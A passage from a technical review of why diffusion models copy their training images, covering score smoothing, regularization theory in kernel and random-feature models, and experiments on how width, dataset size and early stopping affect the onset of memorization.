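|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,250 | 22.2 | 2.5 |
| Straight between the points | 125 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Divided by 10 | 125 | 2.2 | 0.25 |

The straightened score weakens the pull in the gap but not near the data, where nearly all the training loss arises. Chen found that two-layer networks trained with weight decay learn functions with nearly this shape, and that stronger decay lengthens the straight section.

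Smoothing also changes what the sampler produces. In the two-point case, which Chen solves exactly, trajectories that start in the straight section spread out to fill the gap between the training points, and the rest still end as copies. If the training points lie on a line in a higher-dimensional space, the smoothed score still removes all the noise perpendicular to the line, so the new samples lie on the line between the examples. The Tikhonov penalty leaves noise in every direction. For photographs, smoothing could therefore produce a clean new picture where the Tikhonov penalty would produce a grainy copy.

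However, mild smoothing removes few copies. If the score matches the empirical one out to one noise width, about 84% of samples still end at one of the two training points. Chen's proof that the straightened shape is nearly optimal requires a closer match, out to about 1.9 noise widths, and about 97% of samples are then still copies. Networks that Chen trained without weight decay on points around a circle also generated samples between neighbouring points, so weight decay is not the only source of smoothing. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) observes that larger networks reproduce more of the empirical score's spikes, and proposes directly smoothing the softmax weights in the training target.

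Ruthotto and Treister (2026), in *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching*, compare penalties on size and smoothness and measure the fit. Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion in which the model learns the velocity that carries noise to data. They represent the velocity with splines (piecewise polynomials) in one and two dimensions and solve for it exactly, so neither a network nor an optimiser can affect the result. Their size penalty and that of Baptista and colleagues both treat each input separately, but theirs weights all locations equally, while Baptista and colleagues' penalty follows the density of the noised data. Ruthotto and Treister show that if the weight on their size penalty grows too slowly as the noise vanishes, the velocity approaches the one that copies the training data. If the weight grows fast enough to prevent this, the velocity stays bounded, and a heavy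 penalty leaves samples close to the starting noise.

The size penalty had the highest error on all six test distributions, by a factor of 1.5 to 6.2. Error here is total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for pure copying. On a distribution with three peaks, 31% of the size penalty's samples fell within 0.001 of a training point, against 15% to 17% with penalties on the velocity's first or second derivatives. The second-derivative penalty was also competitive with carefully tuned kernel density estimates. With 1,000 examples, its error was lower than theirs on data along two spirals (0.207 against 0.268) and slightly higher on the three-peaked distribution (0.047 against 0.043).

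Linking neighbouring inputs may not be enough in high dimensions. Ruthotto and Treister prove that a penalty on derivatives of order $k$ keeps the velocity away from the one that copies the training examples in $D$ dimensions if $2k>D$ and the training points are in general position. If $2k<D$ and the penalty's weight stays bounded, the velocity approaches the copying one, because a narrow spike around each example occupies so little volume that it adds almost nothing to the penalty. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the condition $2k>D$ would require derivatives of order at least 1,537. They leave open whether a trained network could provide the same stability with a manageable amount of computation.

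## What exactly solvable models say about weight penalties and width

In a neural network, the weights of each layer multiply the output of the layer before, so nobody can write down in advance where training with weight decay will end. Theorists therefore study simpler models whose output is a weighted sum of fixed functions,

$$f(z)=\sum_j a_j\,\phi_j(z),$$

in which training adjusts only the coefficients $a_j$. The functions $\phi_j$ can be highly nonlinear in the noisy input $z$. Because $f$ is linear in the coefficients, however, the denoising loss is a simple quadratic function of them, and weight decay becomes a ridge penalty, a multiple $\kappa$ of the sum of squared coefficients. The best coefficients then have an exact formula, and with some further mathematics so does the error on new data.

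Some real networks behave almost like this. If a network is so wide that its weights barely move from their starting values during training, its output changes almost linearly with the weights. Researchers call this lazy training, and it is equivalent to a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs.

### How a ridge penalty and early stopping shrink the fit

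In a linear model, certain combinations of coefficients, called directions, can be fitted independently. The strength $s$ of a direction measures how much it affects the output on the training data. Directions tend to be strong when they correspond to patterns that many examples share and weak when they correspond to details of a single example.

If $a^*$ is the value that fits the training data best along one direction, the penalised loss there is $s(a-a^*)^2+\kappa a^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

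$$a=\frac{s}{s+\kappa}\,a^* .$$

With $\kappa=1$, a direction of strength 100 keeps 99% of its best-fitting value, while one of strength 0.01 keeps 1%. A ridge penalty therefore removes weak directions first, which is the main reason to hope that weight decay suppresses copying before it damages the general pattern.

Stopping training early has nearly the same effect. Suppose that training starts from zero and closes the gap to $a^*$ at a rate $s/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data. After a training time $\tau$, the coefficient has reached a fraction $1-e^{-s\tau/d}$ of $a^*$. The two factors are similar when

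$$\kappa=\frac{d}{\tau}.$$

| Strength s | Kept with penalty κ = 1 | Kept after training time τ = d |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 91% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1% |

When training combines both, the fraction is $\frac{s}{s+\kappa}\big(1-e^{-(s+\kappa)\tau/d}\big)$. If $\tau$ is much shorter than $d/\kappa$, the penalty barely changes this fraction, so it matters only in sufficiently long runs, as with decoupled weight decay.

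An alternative to shrinking weak directions is to cut them off completely. According to *Denoising Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026), Urfin and colleagues studied this kind of truncation for diffusion models. The paper itself studies a different hard limit, on the rank of the model's output.

### What happens as the penalty weakens

*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a kernel method over the full range from strong to weak regularization. The method can approximate any function, including the empirical score, so limited capacity cannot prevent copying. The analysis fits a separate model at each noise level and lets the number of examples $n$ grow in proportion to the dimension $d$. The main results concern training time, and an appendix proves the corresponding results for a ridge penalty.

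With a moderate penalty, the trained model has two parts. One is a linear function of the noisy input, which acts everywhere. The other is a set of offsets, one for each training example, which act only very close to that example. Along a direction in which the training data have variance $v$, the linear part of the learned score is

$$-\frac{z}{\sigma^2+\kappa+\alpha^2 v\,\dfrac{\kappa}{\kappa+\gamma}},$$

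where $\alpha$ scales the clean example, $\sigma$ is the noise level, and $\gamma$ measures how nonlinear the kernel is. For Gaussian data, the true score is $-z/(\sigma^2+\alpha^2 v)$. If the kernel is linear, $\gamma$ is zero, and the learned score approaches this form as the penalty vanishes. With any nonlinearity, the term containing $v$ disappears instead, and the model forgets how much the data vary.

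The values below use this formula with $\alpha^2=0.8$, $\sigma^2=0.2$, $v=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$. The errors are mean squared errors in predicting the noise along this direction, and a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1. The correct score is $-z$, so the pull towards zero should have strength 1.

| Penalty κ | Matching training time | Strength of the pull | Training error | Test error |
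|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 d | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1 | d | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 0.24 | 4.2 d | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 10 d | 1.43 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 100 d | 3.54 | 0.10 | 2.09 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 d | 4.79 | 0.002 | 3.67 |

The model generalizes when the penalty is of order one, which corresponds to a training time proportional to $d$. The test error is lowest near $\kappa=0.24$. The offsets develop over a training time roughly proportional to $n$, and they develop sooner when the kernel is more nonlinear.

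Below that range, the model overfits without copying. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that if the penalty shrinks like a power of $1/d$, the training error vanishes while the test error levels off at $\alpha^2/\sigma^2$ times the average variance of the data, which is 4 in this example. The linear part treats the whole input as noise, and the offsets correct the resulting errors on the training examples.

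Samples from this model are not copies because the sampler almost never encounters the offsets. In high dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.02 for a CIFAR-10 picture. A sampling path that starts from random noise therefore stays nearly perpendicular to every training example. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that, for training times up to almost $d^{7/6}$, the full model's paths become indistinguishable from those of its linear part alone. They expect this to hold for longer training.

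These samples are new but poor. A model that treats its whole input as noise predicts the average of the data for every input. If it did so at every noise level, all samples would collapse towards that average, and the model would have, in Marion and Wu's terms, novelty without fidelity.

Copying begins only when the penalty falls below every fixed power of $1/d$, or when training lasts longer than every fixed power of $d$. The model then approaches the empirical score, and the test error doubles, to 8 in the example. Half of this error comes from missing the correct clean example and half from returning an unrelated training example instead. To prove that the test error converges to this value, Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues had to restrict the model's predictions to a bounded region containing the training data, because otherwise the error can grow without limit.

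### What this means for weight decay

In this theory, even an extremely weak penalty prevents copies, but good samples require a penalty of about the right size. In an experiment that only counted copies, almost every penalty would appear successful.

No single penalty suits every direction either. In the example, $\kappa=0.24$ gives the correct pull in a direction with variance 1. If the variance is 0.01 and everything else stays the same, the best value is about 0.0075, some 30 times smaller. At $\kappa=0.24$, the pull in that direction would be 2.2 instead of the correct 4.8, so the sampler would leave too much noise there. In photographs, low-variance directions carry much of the fine detail, which could partly explain why strong weight decay made the FID so much worse in Gu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

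The best amount of regularization also depends on the noise level, whereas an ordinary diffusion network uses the same weights and decay coefficient at every level. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues compared three schedules that set a separate training time for each noise level, using 800 examples of 720-dimensional Gaussian data. One schedule had the lowest test error at every noise level, but another came slightly closer to the true distribution when the sampler stopped before removing all the noise. The penalty with the lowest denoising error may therefore not give the best generator.

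The theory fails to describe how easily image networks copy. Gu and colleagues' U-Net, trained on 1,000 pictures with mild weight decay or none, produced mostly copies within about 78,000 steps. The number of pictures and their dimension don't obviously explain the failure, because 1,000 pictures with 3,072 dimensions each are within the theory's range of $n$ proportional to $d$.

A more likely cause is the simplicity of the model. Before the copying stage, it generates only Gaussian distributions, so its samples can reflect the average and covariance of the training pictures, but not edges, objects or other structure that those two quantities don't capture. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues write that generating such structure requires a network that learns its own features, an architecture with built-in structure such as convolution, or data with low intrinsic dimension. Image U-Nets have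 the first two, and photographs may provide the third.

The penalty also differs from ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. In lazy training, a ridge penalty on the function corresponds to penalizing how far the weights move from their starting values. The kernel also has no normalization layers, which in a U-Net turn part of the decay into a change of learning rate. The order in which a penalty removes directions may well carry over to real networks, but the numerical thresholds probably do not.

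### Width as the number of random features

A kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide network, so it cannot show the effect of width. For that, George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, analyse a two-layer network with a finite number $p$ of hidden units,

$$s_A(z)=\frac{A}{\sqrt p}\,\varrho\!\left(\frac{Wz}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $\varrho$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU. The first layer $W$ is random and stays fixed, and training adjusts only the second layer $A$. Each hidden unit is thus a random feature, and $p$ is the width. The data are Gaussian, and $p$, $n$ and $d$ all grow in proportion.

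The number of noise draws per training example, $m$, also matters. In a theoretical model, one can generate $m$ noisy versions of each example in advance and train only on those. Ordinary training draws fresh noise on each pass through the data, so $m$ grows with the number of passes, up to 40,000 in Gu and colleagues' runs.

George and colleagues find that the model's behaviour changes when the number of features $p$ equals the number of examples $n$. With unlimited noise draws, the test error at low noise is small when $p<n$, but it rises rapidly as $p$ approaches $n$. When $p>n$, the training error is small and the test error is high. They interpret this as the start of memorization, which they define as a learned score close to the empirical score.

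More noise draws help a narrow model ($p<n$) but harm a wide one ($p>n$). The narrow model cannot fit every example separately, so additional draws give it a more accurate average. For the wide model, additional draws specify the empirical score more completely, and the learned score near each training example comes to point straight at that example.

With a single noise draw per example, the test error peaks at $p=n$ and then falls as the model widens. At low noise, it stays at least a hundred times lower than with unlimited draws, and George and colleagues see no sign of memorization. Whether a given width leads to memorization can therefore depend on how many noisy versions of each example the model is trained on, so an experiment on width has to control the length of training.

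At low noise, a stronger ridge penalty raised the training error and lowered the test error, as one would hope from weight decay. However, this is easy to achieve with Gaussian data that have equal variance in all directions. At very low noise, the penalised model's training error approaches 1, the value for a model that outputs zero, but the true score of such data has almost the same training error. The penalty does little harm here because a flat score is close to correct.

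This advantage disappears when the data lie in a subspace, because the true score is very steep in the directions perpendicular to the subspace. George and colleagues also analyse that case and find that memorization affects only the part of the score along the subspace. A strong penalty would also flatten the perpendicular part, which the sampler needs to bring samples back to the data. A follow-up, *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score* (George and Macris, 2026), studies data on a manifold (a possibly curved, lower-dimensional surface). It shows that if the manifold is close enough to linear, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the manifold's own dimension.

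George and colleagues ran the sampler 5,000 times with their random-feature model. With 50 noise draws per example, copying was frequent when $p>n$ and absent when $p<n$. But each run started from a training example with moderate noise added, at a level of about 0.43. The experiment therefore shows that a wide model often copies a training example when the sampler starts near it, but not whether a sampler starting from pure noise would ever reach one. They also trained U-Nets of two sizes on small black-and-white pictures of clothing, started the sampler in the usual way, and again found more copying with more parameters per example.

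### Width in conditional models

*Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* extends this theory to models that receive a condition, such as a low-resolution version of the picture to be generated. Every training example has its own condition, and the test uses conditions that are not in the training data. The paper splits the test error into the error in predicting the average picture for a condition and the error in reproducing the variation around that average.

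Beyond $p=n$, widening the model makes the average more accurate but reduces the variation below its true value. In the limit of infinite width, the prediction for a new condition no longer depends on the noisy input, and all variation is gone. The prediction is then exactly as accurate as an ordinary ridge regression of the picture on the condition.

This happens because each training condition belongs to a single picture, like the unique labels in Gu and colleagues' experiments, so the model can fit its training data only by ignoring the noisy input. A flexible network could in principle ignore the noisy input for the training conditions alone. In the random-feature model, the same coefficients control the response to the noisy input under every condition, so the model ignores it for new conditions too.

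Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues' model fails in much the same way when it overfits. Without a condition, it predicts the average of all the data for almost any new input, while the random-feature model with a condition predicts the average for that condition. Neither returns a training example, and both lose the variety a generator should have.

For the training conditions themselves, the paper measures memorization by the training loss. When both $p$ and $n$ are large compared with $d$, and the ridge penalty is small, the loss along one direction is

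$$\frac{\alpha^2\,\rho\,v}{\sigma^2+\alpha^2\,\rho\,v},$$

where $v$ is the variance that the condition leaves unexplained, and $\rho$ is roughly the share of the training examples that the features fail to fit. Widening the model lowers $\rho$, while a more informative condition lowers $v$.

Since only the product of $\rho$ and $v$ matters, a good condition can substitute for much of the width. For example, if $\sigma^2=0.02$ and the model fits 90% of the examples, then $\rho=0.1$, and a useless condition ($v=1$) gives a loss of 0.83. A condition that explains 95% of the variance lowers the loss to 0.20. To reach 0.20 with the useless condition, the model would have to be wide enough to fit 99.5% of the examples.

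Some of this drop occurs because the better condition reveals most of the picture, which is not troubling memorization. Even a model with the true score would have a lower loss with that condition, 0.71 instead of 0.98. In the paper's idealised version of super-resolution, the condition fixes some directions exactly and gives no information about the others, and the loss relative to the true score's does not depend on how many directions are fixed. Whether a better condition makes copying start at a smaller width therefore depends partly on whether one counts the parts of the picture that the condition reveals. The paper counts the whole picture, as tests for copied images do.

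The paper's main calculations keep the ridge penalty at 0.00001, so they provide no evidence on whether a stronger penalty would restore the lost variation. The shrinkage formula suggests that a penalty strong enough to stop the model from fitting its training pictures would also make it use the condition less fully.

### A capacity threshold for Gaussian mixtures

Buchanan et al. use a model that is itself a mixture with $M$ adjustable centres. They explain where copying starts by comparing the training losses of two simple candidates, the true distribution and one that stores only $M$ of the $N$ training examples.

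Let $v$ be the variance within each true cluster. Compared with a model that stores everything, and measured as the squared error in predicting the clean example, the candidates have the following extra losses at noise level $\sigma$:

$$\text{true distribution: } \frac{d\,v}{1+\alpha^2v/\sigma^2},\qquad \text{stored examples: } C\Big(1-\frac MN\Big)d\,v .$$

The constant $C$ lies between 1 and 2. The true distribution loses something because a noisy input does not fully reveal the clean example. The storing model loses nothing on the examples it has kept, but for each of the others it returns the wrong example. Storing becomes cheaper once

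$$\frac MN>1-\frac{1}{C\,(1+\alpha^2v/\sigma^2)} .$$

With $v=1$, $\alpha^2=1-\sigma^2$ and $C=2$, the threshold is 90% of the training set at $\sigma^2=0.2$ and 60% at $\sigma^2=0.8$. The overall threshold depends on how the training loss weights each noise level, but for a given weighting it is a fixed fraction of $N$.

Buchanan et al. trained models for many combinations of $N$, $d$ and the number of clusters. The smallest $M$ at which at least half of the generated samples were copies was always about $0.8N$. The theory predicted that this threshold would be proportional to $N$, but it did not predict the factor of 0.8 by itself, because Buchanan et al. chose the weighting of the noise levels to match the observed transitions. The fitted weighting also located the transition accurately in combinations that they had held back. A version with simple coloured pictures of clothing instead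 of round clusters showed a similar jump.

They used no weight penalty, and one would probably not help here. The centres of a copying model are training examples, which are only somewhat larger than the true cluster centres, so a penalty on their size would barely distinguish the two. Copying also requires the spread around each centre to shrink to zero, so applying the decay to that parameter as well would push the model towards copying.

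### Why the predictions differ

| Analysis | Model | When copying starts |
|---|---|---|
| George and colleagues | Random features | More features than examples, with many noise draws |
| *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* | Random features with a condition | Gradually, and at smaller widths with better conditions |
| Buchanan et al. | Gaussian mixture | About 0.8 centres per example |
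| Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues | Kernel (infinite width) | Penalty below every power of 1/d |

The thresholds for random features and for mixtures are close when measured in trained parameters per number in the training set. A random-feature model has $p\times d$ trained coefficients and a training set has $n\times d$ numbers, so the threshold $p=n$ means one parameter per number. The mixture's threshold is about 0.8 parameters per number. In both cases, the parameter count at the threshold grows in proportion to the dataset. Gu and colleagues' U-Nets needed more than ten parameters per number, perhaps because they have to learn a way of storing images, while the mixture has one built in.

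George and colleagues find that random-feature models memorize, while Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues find that kernel models almost never copy training examples, even though a random-feature model becomes a kernel method as its width grows. The results differ mostly because the two papers measure different things. George and colleagues infer memorization from a low training error and a high test error, but the kernel model has both when it overfits without producing any copies. They also started their random-feature sampling test next to a training example, whereas Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues start from pure noise.

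The conditional random-feature model supports this explanation. In experiments on Gaussian data that ran the sampler all the way from noise, wide models copied training examples when given a condition from the training set, but no model of any width produced a copy when given a new condition. Unlike noise alone, a training condition identifies which example to return.

The mixture model copies without such help because its softmax weights are always largest for the nearest centre, however far away that is, so every sampling path ends at a centre. The kernel model's offsets, by contrast, fade out a short distance from each example. Gu and colleagues' U-Nets are more like the mixture, since they copied when started from pure noise without any condition. The most detailed theory of weight penalties therefore concerns the kernel model, whose way of copying least resembles that of image networks.

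## Width, dataset size and training time in image models

The CIFAR-10 experiments of Gu and colleagues left open whether narrow networks are unable to copy training images or only start copying them later. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, generated samples throughout training for networks of three widths and recorded when copies first appeared. They found that narrower networks start copying later.

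### When samples become good and when copying starts

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Base widths of 16, 32 and 64 gave networks with about 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. At regular points in training, they generated 10,000 pictures, computed the FID against photographs outside the training set, and counted copies with the one-third test.

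In each run, the FID falls and then flattens at a time $\tau_{\text{gen}}$, when the network's samples are about as good as they will get. Copies of training images appear only after a later time $\tau_{\text{mem}}$, the memorization onset. At width 32, $\tau_{\text{gen}}$ is about 100,000 steps regardless of training set size, while $\tau_{\text{mem}}$ grows in proportion to it, at about 300 steps per image.

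Doubling the width halves both times. For width $W$ and $n$ training pictures, the measurements amount to

$$\tau_{\text{gen}}\approx\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{W},\qquad \tau_{\text{mem}}\approx\frac{9{,}600\,n}{W}.$$

| Width | Good samples from step | Copying from step, 1,024 pictures | Copying from step, 4,096 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 188,000 | 614,000 | 2,460,000 |
| 32 | 94,000 | 307,000 | 1,230,000 |
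| 64 | 47,000 | 154,000 | 614,000 |

The width that looks best depends on when training stops. With 1,024 training images, only the widest of the three networks makes good samples after 60,000 steps, and none has begun to copy. After 250,000 steps, all three make good samples but the widest has begun to copy, so stopping there would suggest that narrow layers prevent copying. After a million steps, all three are copying.

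The number of training steps before copying starts, divided by the number needed for good samples, is about $n/310$ at every width, where $n$ is the number of training images. With fewer than about 310 images, copying therefore starts before the samples are good. With more images, a narrower network has more steps between good samples and copying, but it also needs more steps to reach good samples.

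### Dataset size against parameter count

Bonnaire and colleagues plot this with dataset size on one axis and parameter count on the other. For a given stopping time, a line marks the smallest dataset that a network of each size has not yet begun to copy. If training stops at $\tau_{\text{gen}}$, the line is nearly flat, at roughly 310 pictures. By the formulas above, it moves up to about 900 pictures if training stops at $3\tau_{\text{gen}}$, and to about 2,500 at $8\tau_{\text{gen}}$.

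The line is expected to settle at a final position if training continues forever. Above that position, the network has too few parameters to represent the empirical score and can never copy the whole training set. Between the line's first and final positions, only stopping training early enough prevents copying. Parameter count strongly affects the final position but has little effect on the first.

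In one run, at width 32 with 32,768 training images, the loss on new images was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps, although according to the formula copying should have started at 9.8 million. That network has only about 120 parameters per training image, so it may be too small to copy this many.

### Why more data delays copying

Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying started later in proportion to the number of training pictures, even when every step used the whole training set. This ruled out repetition as the explanation, because each picture appeared once per step whatever the size of the set. With batches of a fixed size, repetition could have explained the delay, since a network would see each of 1,000 pictures ten times as often as each of 10,000 in the same number of steps.

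Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, offer a better explanation, based on kernel methods. Training fits a pattern at a speed that depends on how much of the noised data the pattern covers. The true score consists of broad patterns that draw on all the examples, so their speed does not depend on $n$. The pull towards a single training example matters only close to that example, and at low noise that neighbourhood holds just $1/n$ of the data. The network therefore learns the pull $n$ times more slowly. Favero and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed,

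$$\tau_{\text{mem}}\gtrsim \frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\nu$ depends on the smoothness of the kernel. It is 1 for the kernel of a very wide ReLU network and 2 for random features. Halving the noise level thus doubles the bound for the first and quadruples it for the second. In experiments with one-hidden-layer networks, the onset followed this scaling, even when the hidden layer was free to learn its own features.

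Bonnaire and colleagues derive the same dependence on $n$ for the random-feature model of George and colleagues, and their formula also covers width. For $p$ features, with $p$ larger than $n$, the onset is proportional to

$$\frac{p}{s^2+v^2\big(\sqrt{p/n}-1\big)^2},$$

where $s$ and $v$ depend on the activation function and the noise level. For a very wide model, this approaches $n/v^2$, and the width cancels. If $s$ is negligible, going from $p=10n$ to $p=100n$ brings the onset forward only from $2.1\,n/v^2$ to $1.2\,n/v^2$.

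The theory therefore does not explain why doubling the U-Nets' width halved the time before they began copying. A likely reason is that more weights contribute to each output in a wider layer, so a step at the same learning rate changes the network's function more. This would also explain why $\tau_{\text{gen}}$ shrank by the same factor. If so, narrowing these networks delayed copying only by slowing all of their learning.

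Researchers disagree about whether the onset of copying depends on the number of training steps or the number of passes through the data. Favero and colleagues found that it came after nearly the same number of steps with small batches as when every step used the full dataset. Marion and Wu varied the batch size from 16 to 128 and found that the number of steps before copying was inversely proportional to batch size, so copying started after a fixed number of passes. The optimisers may explain the difference. Batch size affects only the noise in a step, not its average, under plain gradient descent, but under Adam, which Marion and Wu used, the noisier gradients of small batches shrink the useful part of the step. Until someone settles this, a stopping time measured at one batch size may not be safe at another.

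### Stopping half-billion-parameter models early

Favero and colleagues tested early stopping on much larger U-Nets, with about 500 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. On the smallest set, the network has about 80 parameters for every number in its training data, whereas Gu and colleagues' networks copied nearly everything with 11 to 14 parameters per number. The larger network still went through a phase without copies, so lack of capacity cannot explain that phase.

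In every run, the losses on training and held-out pictures first fell together and then separated, and copies began to appear around the time they separated. The separation came later in proportion to the size of the training set. By the end of training, the share of copies ranged from 1% on the largest set to 100% on the smaller ones. The 16,384-picture model, when stopped at the separation point, had an FID of 5.4 against all of CIFAR-10 and produced no copies. Copying could not have produced that FID, because the reference set was much larger than the training subset.

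They also trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and started both samplers from the same noise. The two models produced nearly identical faces until the onset of memorization, after which each produced faces increasingly like its own training pictures. This is good evidence, without relying on a distance threshold, that the early models had learned something about faces in general. However, the details of the early faces were more coherent than the faces as a whole.

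Early stopping cannot make up for a dataset that is too small. Favero and colleagues show this with strings from an artificial grammar in which rules combine symbols into larger and larger units. A model needs about 4,096 examples to learn all the rules of one such grammar. A model trained on 256 strings produced valid strings only once it had started to copy its training data. With 16,384 strings, well before the model began copying, fewer than 15% of its outputs broke a rule.

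The onset of memorization also grew linearly with dataset size when Marion and Wu fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, and in a text diffusion model with 165 million parameters. They conclude that this largely explains why practical image models rarely copy their training images. Even if memorization began after one training step per image, a model trained on a billion images would need a billion steps to reach that point.

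That is a long extrapolation from sets of at most 32,768 pictures, and it concerns the typical picture. Duplicated pictures can appear as copies much sooner, and unique pictures also differ in how early they appear. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* that faces with common combinations of attributes appeared as copies earlier than faces with unusual combinations.

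### Larger models copy sooner but make better pictures first

Marion and Wu trained U-Nets of five sizes, from 3 to 201 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 subsets of 2,048 to 16,384 images. The larger models began memorizing sooner, but their best samples before that point were better. More training data delayed memorization and also improved the best samples.

The ratio of parameters to data does not explain these results on its own. Enlarging the model and removing data both raise the ratio, but enlarging the model improves the best samples, while removing data makes them worse.

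Marion and Wu measured quality by the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of image features along many one-dimensional projections. Like the FID, it is nearly the same for training and test pictures, so it does not show when memorization begins. Both measures also fell, rose and fell again within a single run, so a developer who stopped at the first rise could miss much better samples later. Marion and Wu note a similar temporary rise in Bonnaire and colleagues' results for 1,024 faces, though they saw none in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger and more varied set of photographs.

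The loss on held-out images shows when memorization begins, but it is a poor guide to image quality. One could therefore use the held-out loss to set the latest acceptable stopping point, then choose among the earlier checkpoints by image quality.

After the onset, the share of copies rose more slowly on larger training sets. Gu and colleagues trained on larger subsets for proportionally more steps, which should cancel the linear delay in onset, yet copying still fell steeply as the subsets grew. The drop probably reflects a slower rise after the onset, or a limit on how many pictures the network could store, rather than a later start.

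### When width changes more than speed

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compared a wider range of widths, using artificial strings instead of pictures. Their training set had 20,000 different strings of 16 symbols, generated by a hierarchical grammar like the one above. A U-Net with 4,096 channels reproduced training strings in more than 95% of its output within 4,000 passes. A network with 256 channels barely reached 10% after 100,000 passes.

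In this experiment, width affected more than the speed of learning. If the network that was 16 times narrower had only learned 16 times more slowly, it would have reached 95% after about 64,000 passes, but it fell far short of that even with more training. The wider networks also learned to produce valid strings slightly later, so the period between valid output and copying shrank as width increased. Bonnaire and colleagues' wider networks, by contrast, reached good samples sooner.

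The narrow network has a low share of copies, even though a crude count suggests it has enough parameters to store every training string. It has roughly 1.6 million parameters, or 80 per string, and about 33 bits are enough to specify any valid string. The network may lack a way to use its parameters for storage, or training may not find one.

The count of whole strings understates how much the narrow network copied. Its output contained half-strings from the training set more often than expected by chance, especially those built from the most common rule, and this bias was stronger than in the wider networks. A similar problem appeared on CelebA, where Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compared U-Nets with 63 and 109 million parameters that differed in both width and depth. The smaller network started copying later and copied more slowly, but it spent longer in a phase when it overproduced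 faces with common attributes, and its FID rose during that phase. The one-third test does not detect this problem because it checks only for copies of whole pictures.

*Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* reports a sweep of widths 16 to 128 on CelebA that helps separate parameter count from training time. Each U-Net trained for 200,000 steps without weight decay. The results below are for the weakest condition, a version of the face reduced to two by two pixels, and the parameter counts assume the same sizes as Bonnaire and colleagues' networks, whose design the sweep follows:

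| Training pictures | Width | Parameters per picture | Copies, training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 64 | about 2,000 | 75% |
| 8,192 | 128 | about 8,000 | 100% |
| 32,768 | 128 | about 2,000 | 4.5% |

Two of these networks have the same number of parameters per picture, but one copied 75% of the time and the other 4.5%. Bonnaire and colleagues' formula predicts that memorization starts twice as late in the network trained on more pictures, because it has four times as many pictures and only twice the width. Training time can therefore explain the difference in copying, which parameters per picture cannot, although three results are too few to confirm the formula.

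With 8,192 pictures and a stronger condition of eight by eight pixels, 96% of the samples were copies even at width 16. At new conditions, copies were rare, but wider U-Nets produced less varied samples, as the random-feature theory predicts. With 8,192 training pictures, the variance among samples for the same condition fell by a factor of 10 to 100 between widths 16 and 128 in most settings, a loss that counting copies at new conditions would not detect.

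### A narrow network trained to the end or a wide one stopped early

With 4,096 training faces, Bonnaire and colleagues' U-Net at width 64 reaches good samples after 47,000 steps and starts copying at about 614,000. At width 16, it needs 188,000 steps to reach good samples and starts copying at about 2.5 million. Each step of the wider network takes roughly 16 times as much computation, so reaching good samples takes about four times as much in total. Both networks start copying after about 13 times as many steps as they need for good samples, which leaves plenty of room to stop training in between.

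Marion and Wu's results favour the wide network, because larger models produced better samples before memorization began. Training the narrow network to the end would avoid copies only if 4,096 pictures were above the diagram's final line for a network of that size. The lines were measured only up to eight times $\tau_{\text{gen}}$, which is too early to tell. Even if the narrow network never copied a whole face, it might overproduce common features, as the smaller networks of Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues did.

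However, a network that is too small to copy its training images has the advantage that further training will not make it copy them. Anyone who obtains a wide network can train it past the onset of memorization. This is a particular risk in fine-tuning on a handful of images, because memorization starts sooner when there are fewer images.

Early stopping also depends on recognising the right moment. In *Early-stopping Too Late?*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues point out that stopping when the model best matches the target distribution gives no explicit guarantee against memorization. In Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments on strings, the held-out loss generally began to rise before the excess of common features appeared. But the two could happen close together, so a developer who saves checkpoints too rarely might not have one from between them.

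A large learning rate could restrain memorization permanently, since the theorem of Wu and colleagues holds however long training runs. Marion and Wu obtained better samples at higher rates, but they did so before the onset of memorization, a stage the theorem does not cover. They could not raise the rate much further because training diverged above their highest value. Bonnaire and colleagues doubt that the learning rate is the main reason models trained on more data stop copying, since models that already have this restraint also stop copying when trained on more data.

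In exactly solvable models, a ridge penalty has nearly the same effect as stopping training at a particular time, so the right weight decay might also extend the benefit of early stopping by holding a wide network near its early-stopped state. Neither the conditional CelebA sweep nor Marion and Wu's experiments test this. The sweep used no weight decay, and Marion and Wu varied only dataset size, model size, batch size and learning rate.

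### Models that generate network weights

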